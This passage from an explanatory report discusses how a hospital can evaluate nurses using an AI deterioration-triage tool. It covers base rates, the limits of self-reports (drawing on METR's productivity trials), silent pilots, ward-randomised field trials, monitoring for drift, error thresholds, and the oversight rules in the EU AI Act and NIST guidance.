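Suppose the evaluators tell nurses that the tool is "90% accurate" and count every correct flag they ignore as under-reliance. This could be unfair to the nurses. Only about 16% of flags are correct on the wards, compared with 90% in a test where half the patients deteriorate. Now suppose a missed emergency does four times as much harm as a needless call. A nurse should then call the team whenever the chance of an emergency is above

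1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

With no other evidence, the nurse should ignore a flag on the wards but act on one in the test. A nurse who knows neither how common emergencies are nor how the evaluators weigh the two errors can't work this out.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that this problem affects much of the research on AI-assisted decisions. In their view, an experiment can show that people decide badly only if a perfectly rational participant could have found the best answer from the information provided. That participant would need to know the available choices, the scoring rule, and how the information on the screen relates to the outcome. Of the 46 studies they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

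An imaginary study illustrates the argument. People book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. They see the AI's confidence in each prediction but don't know how often flights are late, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. The example is less clear-cut than it seems, because an accurate confidence figure for a particular flight would tell participants how likely a delay was. But the figure was described only as "the model's confidence in its prediction", so participants could not be sure that it meant this.

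When participants have enough information, evaluators can look for the cause of a poor decision. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four causes: starting with the wrong idea of how common an outcome is, misreading the display, combining the evidence badly, and choosing an action that doesn't fit one's beliefs. A better screen would help a nurse who misreads the display, but a nurse who thinks emergencies are much rarer than they really are needs the correct figure. Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating an ideal participant before the test. If even that participant would gain little from the tool, evaluators can't learn much from the test about how well nurses use it.

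This argument limits what evaluators can say about why nurses make mistakes, but they can still measure whether nurses miss fewer emergencies with the tool. Nurses on real wards may not know the base rate either, so a test that supplied it could give too favourable a result. The hospital could tell a random half of the participants that only about one flag in six is correct. If they do better than the other half, the hospital has found an easy way to improve their performance.

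### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Nurses may misjudge whether the tool helps them, so asking them is a risky substitute for measuring its effect, though much easier. The best-known evidence of this kind of misjudgment comes from a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

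That result applies to tools from early 2025 and does not show how today's tools perform. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the researchers think the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Lower pay may have made this worse. Time was also hard to record when people worked on something else while an agent ran.

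A hospital could have the same trouble if nurses who liked the tool avoided shifts without it. The hospital should therefore record who drops out of a trial and which patients nurses leave out.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Large gains are still plausible, but the survey can't establish their size, and only about 2% of the people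 METR emailed responded.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since studied a whole organisation, examining how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check those conclusions. A hospital that wants others to learn from its trial should secure the right to publish before it signs a contract.

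Another problem with trust questionnaires is that trust and behaviour don't always match. The National Academies warned in 2022 that researchers had created many competing trust scales whose reliability and validity remained uncertain. Questionnaires are better for learning what records can't show, such as why nurses override a flag or whether the alerts exhaust them.

### The silent pilot

In a silent pilot, the tool scores live patients but staff don't see the results. The pilot shows whether readings reach the tool in time, how many flags it would produce each shift, and how accurate it is on local patients. Zack and Skryabin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, recommend this kind of local validation for software that predicts individual patients' risks, because hospitals differ in their data and ways of working.

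A silent pilot also gives the hospital baselines for the tool alone and for current practice on the same patients. The evaluators need to decide in advance what to do if the hidden scores reveal an emergency that staff have missed. The ethical choice is to tell the staff, but the evaluators should still record the case as a miss under current practice.

The pilot can't show how people will respond. The National Academies describe an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers discovered the obstacles only by studying the clinics.

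### The field trial

The next step is to switch the tool on for some wards. Choosing wards at random is better than choosing patients, because a nurse who gets used to the tool may also change how she assesses patients without it. The drawback is that patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each one provides less new information:

effective number of patients = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

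Here m is the number of patients per ward and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 12 wards of 500 patients each and a correlation of 0.01, the 6,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Adding wards would help more than adding patients to each ward.

The trial should measure harm to patients as well as the nurses' actions. Transfers to intensive care are hard to interpret, because an increase could mean that patients are getting worse or that staff are noticing deterioration sooner. The CONCERN study had more transfers but also shorter stays and less sepsis. The delay between the first signs of deterioration and treatment is a clearer measure.

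Novelty can distort the results in either direction. Nurses may double-check a new tool for a few weeks and then stop, or ignore it until they have seen it catch an emergency. The evaluators should report results monthly and continue the trial until they level off. Mistakes in the earlier simulation harm no patients, so participants may take less care than they would on a ward. They may also take more care because they know someone is watching. Unannounced drills during ordinary shifts, with an actor as the patient and enough staff to keep real patients safe, would help show how closely behaviour in the simulation matches behaviour at work.

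### Monitoring and updates

After deployment, the tool's apparent accuracy can be misleading because staff act on its flags. If a nurse responds to a correct flag and treatment prevents the emergency, the record shows a flagged patient who never deteriorated, which looks like a false alarm. The tool therefore seems to produce more false alarms as the team gets better at preventing emergencies. Reviewers can reduce this problem by checking a sample of flagged patients' records for signs that they needed treatment.

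Weidinger and colleagues recommend using post-deployment results to correct the earlier tests. If nurses caught 40% of the tool's misses in the simulation but catch only 20% on the wards, the simulation was probably too easy, and the hospital should change it before testing another product.

The patients, the tool and the work can all change. A winter flu outbreak could alter what normal readings look like, which is known as drift. The National Academies recommend keeping a log of unexpected behaviour and testing with users before each software update, particularly one that changes what users see or how the system behaves. Zack and Skryabin add version control and criteria for going back to an earlier version. They also describe the US predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer update a medical AI after release if it has specified the changes and the tests in advance.

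A single model update can change a team's performance substantially. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. An assessment of teams using the older model would have badly underestimated teams using the newer one. This was a pilot on a single task, and it had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped. But the design suits testing updates, because nobody has to work without AI. A hospital could randomly give nurses the old or new version of an AI model and have them judge the same patients.

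### Matching risks to measures

No single test covers all the risks. The hospital can use this table as a starting point and add whatever its hazard analysis finds.

| Risk | Measure | Method | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real benefit | Missed emergencies and needless calls per 1,000 patients | Simulation, then field trial | Gains in the simulation disappear on the wards |
| Over-reliance | Share of the tool's misses that nurses catch | Simulation with tool errors | Nurses catch fewer than they do without the tool |
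| Under-reliance | Share of correct flags that nurses act on | Simulation and alert records | Nurses dismiss flags without looking at the patient |
| Misleading explanations | Acceptance of right and wrong flags | Show explanations to a random half of nurses | Acceptance rises equally for both |
| Unequal decisions | Misses and overrides for each patient group | Compare patients with the same score | Nurses override flags more often for one group |
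| Poor coordination | Time from flag to treatment | Ward simulation with several staff | Two people each think the other is responding |
| Misplaced confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy | Ask for confidence after each case | Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't |
| Deskilling | Accuracy without the tool | Repeated tests, with a group that never uses it | Users' scores fall further than non-users' |
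| Overload | Time that flags require and time on the rota | Silent pilot and alert records | Flags go unanswered at night |
| Drift or a faulty update | Flags and misses for each version | Monitoring and repeat tests | The number of flags jumps after an update |

### How good is good enough?

In the invented results, the tool prevents 3.7 missed emergencies per 1,000 patients and causes 5.9 extra needless calls. It therefore does less harm than current practice if a missed emergency is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a needless call, which few people would dispute. The tool alone would miss 2.0 emergencies, slightly fewer than nurses using the tool, but would cause 98 needless calls instead of 28. Removing the nurses would make sense only if a missed emergency were at least about 700 times as bad as a needless call.

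Some patients would be worse off despite these totals. Among emergencies that the tool doesn't flag, misses triple from 0.4 to 1.2 per 1,000. One can argue that the hospital should accept this because far more patients benefit, and more would come to harm without the tool. The argument against is that patients with unusual symptoms would lose protection they now have, and they might mostly belong to one group. A hospital could set a separate limit on this kind of miss and redesign the display if the tool exceeds it, for example by reminding nurses that the score doesn't take speech into account.

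Testing for rare errors also takes many cases. If a test of n independent cases produces no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). For 100 cases, that is a rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases with no severe errors, which is more than most simulations could include. A hospital that needs this level of assurance has to expand the trial slowly and agree in advance when it would stop.

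Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tries to calculate how accurate an AI must be for a given nurse and task. The main model is

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

where reliance is the share of advice that the nurse follows. It assumes that less experienced nurses follow more advice, as do nurses with complex tasks. The table shows the minimum AI accuracy for two targets.

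| Nurse and task | Errors below 10% | Errors below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| New nurse, complex task | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 0.81 | 0.54 |

Tajima estimated how reliance changes with accuracy from three experiments in which online workers, not nurses, predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and complexity rather than estimating them. The paper calls the thresholds illustrative.

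The formula also assumes that a nurse who rejects the advice is always right. Tajima therefore tried a second version that included the nurse's own mistakes. In that version, no AI could keep errors below 10% for experienced nurses on simple tasks, who follow the AI least, if their own judgement was right 70% of the time or less. Another version assumed that nurses were better at catching wrong advice. This lowered the AI accuracy that a new nurse needed on complex tasks to meet the 20% target from 0.78 to as low as 0.52. The hospital can't choose a sensible threshold without measuring how often its nurses catch errors.

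Overall accuracy is a poor standard for triage. If 2% of patients deteriorate, a tool that never flags anyone is 98% accurate and would meet every threshold in the table.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives two new dates: 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the Annex III uses as stand-alone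 systems. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, but a triage tool that counts as a medical device may come under the later date.

Developers who follow the EU's official standards can presume that they comply with the matching requirements. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, so developers still had no finished standard for showing that human oversight works.

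In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and covers human oversight as well as the model. NIST has also piloted a programme called ARIA, which includes tests of the model, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and field tests in which people use an application under more realistic conditions. The field tests come closest to testing the team, but ARIA doesn't oblige a hospital to run them.

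The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that existing techniques such as the NIST framework may not be enough where AI is part of a safety system. It also identifies a conflict between medicine and safety engineering: medical AI often advises a clinician who remains responsible for the patient, whereas safety engineers usually expect a system to be demonstrably safe before deployment, without relying on a person to catch its errors. The experiments on over-reliance support the engineers' caution. But a triage tool that would be unsafe alone can still be useful to nurses, so the hospital needs evidence of how the nurses and the tool perform together.

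Clinical reporting guidelines cover some of that evidence. CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials, calls for researchers to explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions and to describe any analysis of its errors. DECIDE-AI, for early studies in live care, also covers how users interact with the system. Neither guideline requires a hospital to carry out a study.

None of these rules or guidelines explicitly requires a test that compares nurses using the tool with nurses working without it and with the tool alone. A developer could satisfy Article 14 with an override button and clear instructions, even if nurses rarely overrode the flags they should have. A hospital can ask for more in its contract, including the results of a team test, notice of every update, and time to repeat the test before the new version is used on the wards.
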